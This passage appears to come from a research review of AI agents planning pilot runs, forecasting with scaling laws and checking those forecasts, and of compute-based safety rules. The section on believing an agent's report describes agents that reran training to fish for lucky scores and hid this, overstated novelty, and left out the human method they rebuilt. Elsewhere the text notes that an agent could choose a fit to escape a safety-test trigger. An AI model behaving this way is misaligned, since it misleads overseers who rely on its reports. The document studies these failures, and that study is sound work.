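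Yi and Gosai's observations about agents' behaviour are easier to interpret. They report that agents stop early, test the wrong ideas and take shortcuts. These habits would also hurt an agent that had to plan pilot runs. In SLDBench v2, agents often made the mistake of stopping after a few pilot runs that used little compute.

Another way to compare agents with people is by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. One estimate uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% of speed takes roughly $2,500 of human labour. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, even though the experimenters had spent more than $10,000 in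 total.

Those agents started from a record that people had already optimized heavily, which makes this test harder than most. But the contest again has only one scale, and the record training run takes less than two minutes.

### Ordinary optimizers against language models

Good pilot runs need a lot of tuning, and it isn't clear that a language model should do it. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine tuning methods in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They used autoresearch, a setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that lower its loss. The model had about 50 million parameters, and each training run lasted five minutes. Each method got 24 hours of GPU time in each of three repeats.

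Some methods could only set 14 hyperparameters, while others could rewrite the code. TPE and CMA-ES are classical optimizers, numerical programs that use past results to decide which settings to try next. The table gives the average best loss in bits per byte. The starting loss was about 0.991.

| Method | Best loss | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
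| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, rewriting code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

When the small open model Qwen3.5-27B could only choose settings, it did worse than random search because it kept trying values close to ones it had already tried. Among the top methods, TPE and Opus 4.6 were effectively tied, since the gap of 0.0002 between them is about a tenth of the variation between repeats. The best method was a hybrid called Centaur, in which CMA-ES proposes every setting and shares its internal state with a language model, which can replace the proposal on 30% of the runs.

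These language models are already old. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extended the same setup to nine goals, such as reaching a fixed quality with the fewest tokens or the least memory. TPE now came last by a wide margin, behind six agent systems that used Claude Opus 5. The starting program needed 399 million tokens to reach the target quality. TPE reduced this to 388 million, and the best agent system reduced it to 152 million.

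Part of the reason is that TPE could still change only a fixed list of settings, while the agents could redesign the model. Given both results, an agent that plans pilot runs should probably leave the search over learning rates and batch sizes to a numerical optimizer, perhaps with occasional suggestions from the agent, and use its own judgement for changes that can't be reduced to a list of settings.

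### Whether small-scale gains survive

Several projects have also tried an agent's discoveries at a larger scale. In the best-known success, according to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved the training of a small model. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and that its changes reduced the time for a 24-layer model to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

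If the model's width grows in proportion to its depth, the larger model has about eight times as many parameters in its layers. Lourie and colleagues tested their scaling laws over a similar increase in scale. However, the 11% is the combined effect of all 20 changes, so it doesn't show which of them helped at the larger size, and some may have done harm.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested transfer more systematically, though on a different kind of training. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to fine-tune small models to reduce ten unwanted behaviours, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the researchers chose one of the agents' leading methods and applied it to a larger model. The larger model also improved in all ten cases.

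The largest increase in size was 4.7 times, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to a 14-billion-parameter Phi model. In six of the ten tests, the larger model had at most twice as many parameters. But four of the tests also switched to a different family of models, which makes the success more impressive.

An earlier project was less successful. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which they had worked on. Their second-best method made programming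 performance worse.

The strong model in those experiments had 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. This result doesn't clearly show that scale was the problem, because the data and the training system changed too, and Anthropic tried only one idea with a simple scoring method. But Anthropic's own explanation is that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they are given, which is worrying for anyone who wants to scale up an agent's findings.

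Chen, Wen and Kirchner later avoided the transfer problem by letting an agent work directly on the large model. Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The best set brought the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This approach is possible for fine-tuning because each attempt takes little compute, but 50 full-size pre-training runs would take too much.

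The clearest reversal comes from training the same size of model for longer. Chen, Ge and colleagues took six programs that agents had found using 10-minute runs and trained each for 60 minutes. The savings in the table compare each program after 30 minutes with the starting program at the same quality.

| Goal of the search | Agent system | Saving at 30 minutes | Bits per byte at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
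| Starting program | – | – | 0.9295 |
| Less training time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Less training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Fewer tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Fewer tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Fewer updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
| Fewer updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |

All six were well ahead at 30 minutes, three times the length of the original runs, but behind at 60. Anyone extrapolating from the first half hour would have picked the wrong program every time. The main cause was probably the learning-rate schedule. In GEAR's program, for example, the learning rate had dropped to 2% of its peak by about 27 minutes, so the model learned little after that. The agents' goal was to reach a fixed quality quickly, so this was not a mistake on their part, but the settings they optimized depend on the length of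 the run.

The agents' ideas transferred to longer runs better than their programs did. Chen, Ge and colleagues collected the agents' discoveries and ran a new search that combined and adapted them for one-hour runs. The resulting model reached 0.9112 bits per byte at the same size, clearly better than the starting program's result. Agents can therefore reuse design ideas from small runs in large ones more safely than they can reuse the settings, which they should retune or fit as a function of scale.

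Agents don't always do this unprompted. The image-classifier agent, for example, reused its old settings. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* attributes most of that agent's short-sightedness to its instructions, which were to keep any change that beat the current best and discard the rest. That rule selects for whatever helps at the current scale. The leaderboard for nanochat, the small language model that Karpathy's agent improved, has a better rule, which requires a change to work at several model depths.

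Another approach is to train the agent to extrapolate. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to choose settings for runs that need a lot of compute, based on the results of runs that need little. Before training, the agent picked the smallest available width for the model (the length of its internal vectors) without weighing the loss in quality. Afterwards it reasoned about the trade-off and, on a larger set of options, picked a width of 640, which had never appeared in training. This is encouraging, but 640 was the middle of three options, so an agent that had only learned to avoid extremes would have picked it too.

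None of these projects scores agents on forecasting. They show whether a gain survived at a larger scale, but the agent did not have to predict how large the gain would be. OpenRSI, an open research community, is preparing a pre-training task that comes closer, with models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters and 18,432 hours of H100 time per attempt. That is about 460 times the TasteVal budget, which helps explain why such tests are rare.

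### Whether to believe the agent's report

Owen and Bye give the most detailed evidence on how far to trust an agent's account of its own results. In InnovationEval, Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method, then compared the gain with that of SDPO, a method from a recent human paper that the model had not seen. SDPO trains a model on feedback from its own earlier mistakes.

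On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for that slowdown, it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents reported better results than this. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up and only for some of the measurements. Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up. Both agents also described their methods at length as new and important, though the methods were mostly based on existing work and had little effect.

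Newer models were no more open about their sources. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. It searched the code for "SDPO" as it worked but never mentioned SDPO in its report. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers behind those questions rejected both results.

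Repeating a run and keeping the best result can be seriously misleading when real improvements are small. With seed noise of 0.008, the best of ten identical runs will typically have a loss about 0.012 below the average. For the 1-billion-parameter pilot run, that gap would look like a reduction of about 10% in compute, similar to the speed-up from Karpathy's 20 changes. Karpathy measured that speed-up in fresh runs on a different model, so lucky runs in the original search can't explain it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but all of it disappeared when the experimenters reran the final programs.

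The same habit would distort a scaling law. In the earlier example with four pilot scales, the largest has a weight of 1.6 in the forecast. If an agent reports the best of ten runs there and single runs elsewhere, a 1.7% error in excess loss at that scale makes the forecast 2.8% too low, and reaching the forecast loss would take about 17% more compute than planned. Reporting the best of ten only at the smallest scale would make the forecast too high, because that scale has a negative weight.

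Agents also neglect to use repeated runs to check whether an improvement is real. In TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, according to Jaffe and Sherburn, and models were generally worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant.

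How often agents cheat depends heavily on the setup. Jaffe and Sherburn's auditing agent flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. They attribute this partly to careful instructions and task design. Chen, Wen and Kirchner confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score. They required each agent to write up its method before seeing any results, and a second agent rejected the write-up if it did not match the code. This makes it hard for an agent to change its account of the method afterwards, but it doesn't reveal how many times the agent ran the same method before reporting a score.

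## Checking a forecast before the large run

The accuracy of similar past forecasts helps in judging an agent's forecast, but testing the forecast itself before the large run starts gives better evidence.

### The record of advance forecasts

| Forecast | Extrapolation in compute | Error in loss | When the developers made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | At least 10,000 times | Small, by OpenAI's account | Shortly after the run began |
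| Llama 3 (2024) | 3,800 times | Not a loss forecast | Before the run |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters (2026) | About 300 times | Within 0.2% | Before the result, in public |
| Particle-physics models (2026) | Up to 113 times | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at worst | Before the runs |
| Marin 535B (2026) | About 300 times | 0.058 on average, early in the run | Early in the run, in public |

The two oldest forecasts extrapolate the furthest but are the hardest to check. OpenAI announced its forecast after the run, and Meta would have needed another full-size run to test its forecast of the best model size.

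The best public record comes from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford and posts its forecasts before its runs. In 2026, Will Held and the Marin community released Delphi, a set of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, they predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run. By the corrected Chinchilla numbers, a 0.2% error in loss at that scale corresponds to about 11% in compute, and a 1% error to about 75%.

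Marin's next forecasts were less exact. The team preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token, and the run achieved a lower loss, according to *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the error at under 1%. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports the same accuracy for a model with 67 billion parameters.

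The team then trained a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the public forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. A lower bound is a weaker claim than an ordinary forecast, since only a worse result would count against it. By the time the run finished on 5 November 2026, the team had changed the training data mix twice and lengthened the model's context twice, so the final loss depends on those changes as well as on the scaling law.

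Outside language modelling, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to particle-physics models trained with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five larger models to test it. All five came within 1% of their predicted loss.

Developers rarely publish forecasts that failed, so the true success rate is probably lower than in this record. The successful forecasts also came from research teams rather than agents working alone, and most were forecasts of loss. No public forecast with a stated error covers a scale-up close to the 4,900-fold one in the first section's example.

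### Inspecting the runs and refitting the law

Several checks use only the finished pilot runs, so they take a person's time but almost no compute.

The checker should start with a complete list of runs, including any that the agent left out of the fit. A short program can flag combinations of settings that no pilot run covers. Such gaps caused some of the worst failures on SLDBench v2. Weak tuning usually makes a forecast too optimistic. To look for it, the checker can count the settings tried at each model size and see whether the best learning rate is at the edge of the range searched. If it is, a better value may lie outside the range.

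Before fitting the curve, the agent should also write down a rule for excluding runs. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) excluded three kinds of run: unfinished runs, runs whose loss rose noticeably over any 5% stretch of training, and runs that diverged. They counted a run as diverged if its final loss was above 4, or more than 0.3 above that of the best run with the same model size and data. These limits remove broken runs but are too loose for an agent to use to drop inconvenient points. They also let many badly tuned runs through, so the agent still needs the tuning check.

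Inspecting the list can't reveal a setting nobody thought to vary, or a fault that rarely shows up in the final loss. While preparing the 535B run, Marin's team found a numerical error that, in about one run in ten, made the output layer's parameters collapse in roughly one step in 10,000. Dial credits such discoveries to using the hardware as much as possible in the month before launch and looking through many plots by hand.

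Next, someone other than the agent should refit the scaling law using losses from the training logs, not the agent's summary. This can reveal that the optimizer used for the fit stopped too early, as it did in the Chinchilla paper, or that the agent picked a loss from several repeated runs.

A refit by a second agent is a weaker check if both agents use the same language model, because they may make the same mistake. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that researchers commonly fit scaling laws with one standard routine from the SciPy software library and leave most settings at their defaults. Two agents that learned this habit could get the same wrong answer and appear to confirm each other. A refit with a different method, such as variable projection, is more informative than extra agents using the same one, though no refit can correct losses that were logged incorrectly.

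The checker should then try other formulas and see how much the forecast depends on individual runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about a later stage of training, lets readers do both. For example, dropping the largest pilot run worsens its predictions for held-out runs.

The held-out runs should differ from the pilot runs in the same way the target run does. Bryant and Liu hold out the runs with the most compute in one test and the runs with the most data in another. The data test matters for a model like Marin's, which was trained on nearly 800 tokens per active parameter. A scaling law tested only at about 20 tokens per parameter could be accurate there and still fail for that model.

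The last check on the existing runs is to calculate how much predictions vary across near-optimal fits. For the Delphi runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits whose predictions differed by a factor of at least 14 in compute, yet the Delphi team's own forecast over a similar distance was accurate. A wide range therefore means that the pilot runs alone can't show which fit is right, and the developer needs either more runs or a good reason to prefer one fit. Even when the range is narrow, the forecast can be inaccurate if the formula is wrong or the trend changes beyond the largest pilot run.

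### Predicting a new run in advance

For the next check, which takes more compute, the developer does an intermediate run, larger than any pilot run but much smaller than the target. Before the run starts, the agent should record the predicted loss, a range, the exact settings and the rule for scoring the result in a place it can't edit later. Someone other than the agent should start the run and report the first result, because an agent that controlled the run could repeat it until the loss matched the forecast. Agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval did repeat runs to get better scores.

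Forecasters can easily freeze a forecast but leave its scoring rules open. Li and Liu (2026) acknowledge in *Meta Models* that they settled the scoring rules for their frozen forecast of the Marin 535B run after the first two results had arrived.

Zhao and Ren recommend testing a forecast on held-out scales and repeating runs with different seeds before a developer allocates a larger budget. Because uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, an intermediate run can test much of the extrapolation with little of the compute. If the target has 300 times the compute of the largest pilot run, a run halfway between them on a logarithmic scale uses about 17 times the pilot's compute, or 6% of the target's.

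Checking a forecast of benchmark scores may require a larger intermediate run. In the Delphi models, accuracy stayed near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even though the probability of the right answers improved smoothly. A run below that level can test a forecast of the probabilities but not of accuracy.

For a very large target, the developer can scale up in several steps. Before the 535B run, which used about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Marin completed two runs of about 10²³ FLOP each. Together they used about 8% as much compute as the 535B run, though they also produced useful models. Neither had a loss spike. Dial explains that the team then avoided large departures from those designs, because this evidence of stability would not have applied to a new design.

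Marin also trained a ladder of four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the final compute. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), abnormal gradients (the signals that determine each adjustment to the parameters) appeared in these runs. The team then added a penalty to keep the logits from growing too large. According to Dial, without this penalty the loss grew uncontrollably in models that trained for unusually long.

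Some of the small runs should use settings that are likely to cause trouble. In one of Marin's tests, the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median, which seemed acceptable. When the team raised one learning rate by 20%, the largest spike rose to 60 times the median, and at 40% it reached 700 times. These runs showed that the design had almost no safety margin, and each used only about 1/300,000 of the compute of the 535B run. Moving the affected part of the model to a different optimizer fixed the problem.

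An intermediate run can't show a change that begins only at a larger scale, and it can understate the benefit of a method that helps more as compute grows. Even a larger model may not show a problem if it trains too briefly. When the Marin project scaled its 8-billion-parameter recipe to 32 billion, the loss spiked much more often than it had in the 8-billion model or in trials at 70 billion, according to the project's retrospective on the run.

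### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let $x$ be a run's compute as a multiple of the smallest pilot run's. The target run is at $x = 300{,}000$, and the developer wants to do it only if its loss will be 2.02 or lower.

| Run | Compute, $x$ | Share of the target's compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 3.200 |
| Pilot 2 | 10 | 0.003% | 2.769 |
| Pilot 3 | 100 | 0.03% | 2.470 |
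| Pilot 4 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.264 |
| Intermediate | 10,000 | 3.3% | Not yet trained |

The agent fits $L = 1.80 + 1.40\,x^{-0.16}$, which matches all four pilot runs. It predicts a loss of 2.121 for the intermediate run and 1.99 for the target, so a developer relying only on this forecast would go ahead.

The checker then looks for other curves that fit. A simple way is to try a series of floors, refit the other two numbers each time, and keep every curve that comes within 0.5% of every run's loss. Floors between about 1.61 and 1.91 pass. These curves predict losses of 2.09 to 2.14 for the intermediate run and 1.92 to 2.03 for the target. A full search could find wider ranges, but the target's range already includes losses above 2.02.

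Before the intermediate run starts, the developer writes down three rules:

- Go ahead if the intermediate loss is between 2.09 and 2.14 and, after a refit to all five runs, the whole range for the target is at or below 2.02.
- Buy more evidence if the intermediate loss is between 2.09 and 2.14 but the new range for the target extends above and below 2.02. The next run would be at $x = 30{,}000$ and take 10% of the target's compute.
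- Stop if the intermediate loss is outside 2.09 to 2.14, or if the whole new range is above 2.02. A loss below 2.09 would be good news, but it would also mean that something is wrong with the law or the run, and the developer should find out what before spending more.

The intermediate run gives a loss of 2.126, which is 0.005 above the forecast. Seed noise alone could explain that gap. With five runs, only floors between about 1.75 and 1.86 pass the 0.5% test. The range for the target narrows to between 1.97 and 2.01, and the developer goes ahead with the large run.

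If the result had been 2.135, the top of the new range would have been 2.022. The rules would then have called for another run, even though the agent's forecast was wrong by only 0.014.

The intermediate run uses 3.3% of the target run's compute, so it is worth doing if it has more than about a one-in-thirty chance of preventing a wasted target run. For the larger run at $x = 30{,}000$, that chance must be more than one in ten.

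These rules can still approve a bad run. Suppose the exponent falls from 0.16 to 0.08 at scales above $x = 30{,}000$. The pilot and intermediate runs would be the same, but the target's loss would be 2.024, above the developer's limit. The extra run at $x = 30{,}000$ would not reveal the change either.

### Watching the target run

Once the target run starts, its own losses become the best evidence of its final loss. To use them, the developer needs a predicted loss for each stage of training as well as for the end.

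Li and Liu tested how much the early losses help, using TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting from tables of numbers. They forecast the Marin 535B run from the four ladder runs and the first 3.84% of the run itself. Over the next 14 evaluations, the forecast's average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official scaling law, which used only the ladder. Without the early losses, TabPFN's error was 0.079, worse than the official law's, so the improvement came from the early losses rather than from better extrapolation from the small models.

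The scoring covers only the first 14.6% of training, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts the final loss. In a test on seven finished Delphi runs, adding data from the first 20% of each run cut the average error on the rest of its loss curve by 56%, though the benefit varied between runs.

If the loss departs from the predicted curve, the developer should first pause and diagnose the cause. A rule that ended training whenever the loss was more than 0.03 from the official law would have ended Marin's run early, yet the run finished all 18 trillion tokens. In early September, Hall described it as lining up with the team's predictions. A better rule is to pause when the gap is larger than those seen in earlier runs at the same stage, update the forecast of the final loss with the new data, and stop if the updated forecast no longer meets the requirement. In the invented example, a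 first review after 4% of training would put 12,000 units of compute at risk, slightly more than the intermediate run used.

The learning-rate schedule complicates the comparison because losses partway through a run do not yet include the benefit of decay. To see how its 8-billion-parameter run was doing, Marin used short decay phases. Over the first 200,000 steps, it ran a 1,000-step decay phase in every 10,000 steps, and the model kept learning during these phases. Changes to the training data cause a similar problem, since the loss can move just because the new text is easier or harder to predict. The developer therefore needs a new predicted curve after each change.

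Early monitoring can't catch a failure that develops late, such as a "time-bomb" rounding error. It also helps only if the developer can stop and restart the run. Marin had the hardware for a fixed period, and Dial describes a plan with about 80 days of training and 15 spare days before the December deadline. If the team had found a fatal problem more than 15 days into the run, it could not have restarted and still finished the full run on time.

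## What forecast errors mean for safe compute decisions

Most checks on a forecast are meant to protect the budget by catching a target run that would turn out worse than predicted. Marin called its public forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model a lower bound on performance, which is useful to whoever pays for the run. But a run can also turn out better than predicted, so the people who prepare a model's safeguards need an upper bound.

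### Two directions of error

If a forecast of a model's capability is too high, the developer uses compute on a model that is weaker than expected, and loses mostly money and time. If the forecast is too low, the model is stronger than the developer's safeguards, security and tests were prepared for. That can be dangerous even without a release, because developers use new models internally as agents with access to code and computers.

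Forecasts can overestimate or underestimate the gains from scale, and the two errors tend to have different causes. Badly tuned small models lead to overestimates because they make scaling look too good. Several other faults lead to underestimates. Pilot runs without learning-rate decay understate how much the loss improves with scale, methods whose benefit grows with compute look modest in small runs, and a fitted formula with a floor flattens out even if the real curve doesn't.

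A developer has an obvious reason to investigate a run that does worse than forecast, but much less reason to investigate one that does better. This is why the rules in the worked decision above stopped the project if the loss was below the predicted range as well as above it.

### Why an accurate loss forecast is not enough

Even a perfect loss forecast is not enough to predict how capable the finished model will be, because later training can add a lot of capability with almost no change in pre-training loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Jared Kaplan's figures on this for four OpenAI models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published them in December 2026. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures general capability.

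| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Knowing o3's loss exactly would not have helped anyone predict that it would score 22 points above GPT-4o, because the difference came from reinforcement learning. Three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses also scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the scores come from different evaluation set-ups, so small gaps may mean little.

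Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. Loss is therefore a good guide to whether a run will be worth its price, but a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model could be.

Loss is also an average, so it doesn't show when a particular skill will appear. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His claim is slightly too strong, since OpenAI did forecast one narrow skill, GPT-4's success on some programming exercises.

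People outside a company can be surprised by the loss itself. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In the METR report *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. According to Radar Digital, improvement on measures of capability did not speed up as much.

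A LessWrong user offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, OpenAI's own scaling laws may have predicted the drop well, while anyone extending the public trend would have had no warning of it.

### How rules decide when to test or wait

Laws have mostly set their thresholds by training compute, which a developer can calculate before a run starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶.

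Company frameworks have instead used multiples of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra operations. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models at every sixfold increase, and Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment at a fourfold increase.

The main proposals of late 2026 rely less on compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using loss as a shared safety measure. As Kaplan describes the plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike compute, loss reflects gains in efficiency. But developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so a regulator can't easily compare their loss figures.

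Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), supports publishing losses but not using loss alone as a limit. A cap on loss alone could push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Faisal reports that Kaplan would instead combine three measurements: a capability score after all training, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. However, good capability tests are hard to maintain, and METR's late-2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

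Anthropic's chief executive outlines possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators working inside companies. It would also limit the speed of self-improvement and give the government power over the pace of development. The speed limit would make developers wait a set time, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the wait would be between half the length of such a run and its full length. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

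When a required wait starts after training, the developer can test the finished model to decide whether the wait applies, so the rule still works even if the forecast was wrong. But someone still has to build the tests and safeguards in advance, and they will start late if the forecast is too low.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research, with auditors verifying how the compute is used. Unlike some other proposals, this one doesn't require forecasting any model. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say a year is probably not enough without a more lasting policy to follow it.

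### A fourfold trigger with a 14-fold uncertainty

Suppose a framework requires new safety tests when the next model has four times the effective compute of the last one tested. To apply the rule before training, the developer forecasts the new model's loss and estimates how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach it. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that near-optimal fits to the same pilot runs can differ in their estimates of equivalent compute by a factor of 14 or more. If the developer's estimate is at the geometric midpoint of a 14-fold range, the ends of the range are a factor of 3.7 below and above it.

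| Central estimate | Lowest fit | Highest fit | Does the rule require tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.3 | 3.7 | No, on every fit |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 7.5 | Depends on the fit |
| 4 times | 1.1 | 15 | Depends on the fit |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 37 | Depends on the fit |
| 20 times | 5.3 | 75 | Yes, on every fit |

If the central estimate is between about 1.1 and 15, the developer could avoid the tests by choosing a convenient fit, without misreporting any runs. An agent told to get a run approved quickly could do the same.

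The 14-fold range is a severe case because it comes from forecasts at 300 times the compute of the largest pilot run. By the corrected Chinchilla numbers, quadrupling the compute of a Chinchilla-sized model lowers its loss by about 0.034, or 1.7%. That difference would be detectable with a forecast error of 0.2%, like Delphi's, but not with the 4% error that Choshen and colleagues consider typical of good practice.

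The cautious response is to apply the trigger to the highest forecast among the near-optimal fits. With a 14-fold range, that would mean testing almost every new frontier model. This is probably the better rule anyway, because tests take little compute compared with the training run.

### When algorithms matter more than compute

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. If those totals include all later training, these models fall below SB 53's compute threshold for a frontier model, however capable they are.

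A fixed compute threshold also becomes weaker every year as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves now. Setting the threshold in effective compute corrects for this in principle, but the developer must measure the gain from new algorithms, and that gain can depend on the scale of the test.

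*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic innovation dramatically.

Training compute is still useful to regulators because a very large run is hard to hide and its size is known before it starts. Regulators have good reason to require tests for a model trained with a lot of compute, but low compute is no longer good evidence that a model doesn't need them.

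### Can research accelerate without more compute?

These rules would matter more if agents could improve AI quickly on the computers that developers already have. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, 2025) examines this possibility. Jaffe and Sherburn summarise a software intelligence explosion as one in which improvements to AI software become self-sustaining and capabilities advance rapidly on fixed hardware.

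Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of this process depend on one number:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

If $r$ is 1.2, doubling the research effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then do more than twice as much automated research, so the next improvement comes faster. If $r$ is 0.8, the same doubling makes the software only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows down.

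The dispute is partly about what small experiments can show. A Chinchilla-sized run takes as much compute as 4,900 of the 1-billion-parameter pilot runs in the first section. If the pilot runs are enough to find and confirm improvements, automated researchers have plenty of evidence. But if important results appear only near full scale, extra agents would wait for the same few large runs.

Algorithms that help more at larger scale support the second view. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as good evidence that such algorithms are very important. If so, part of the progress measured in recent years came from growing compute. Compute would not grow in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, so estimates of $r$ from past data would be too high.

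Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure progress between successive models, and compute grows only a few-fold from one to the next. In an invented example, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company uses the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. It finds that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, so the corrected gain is 2.5 times.

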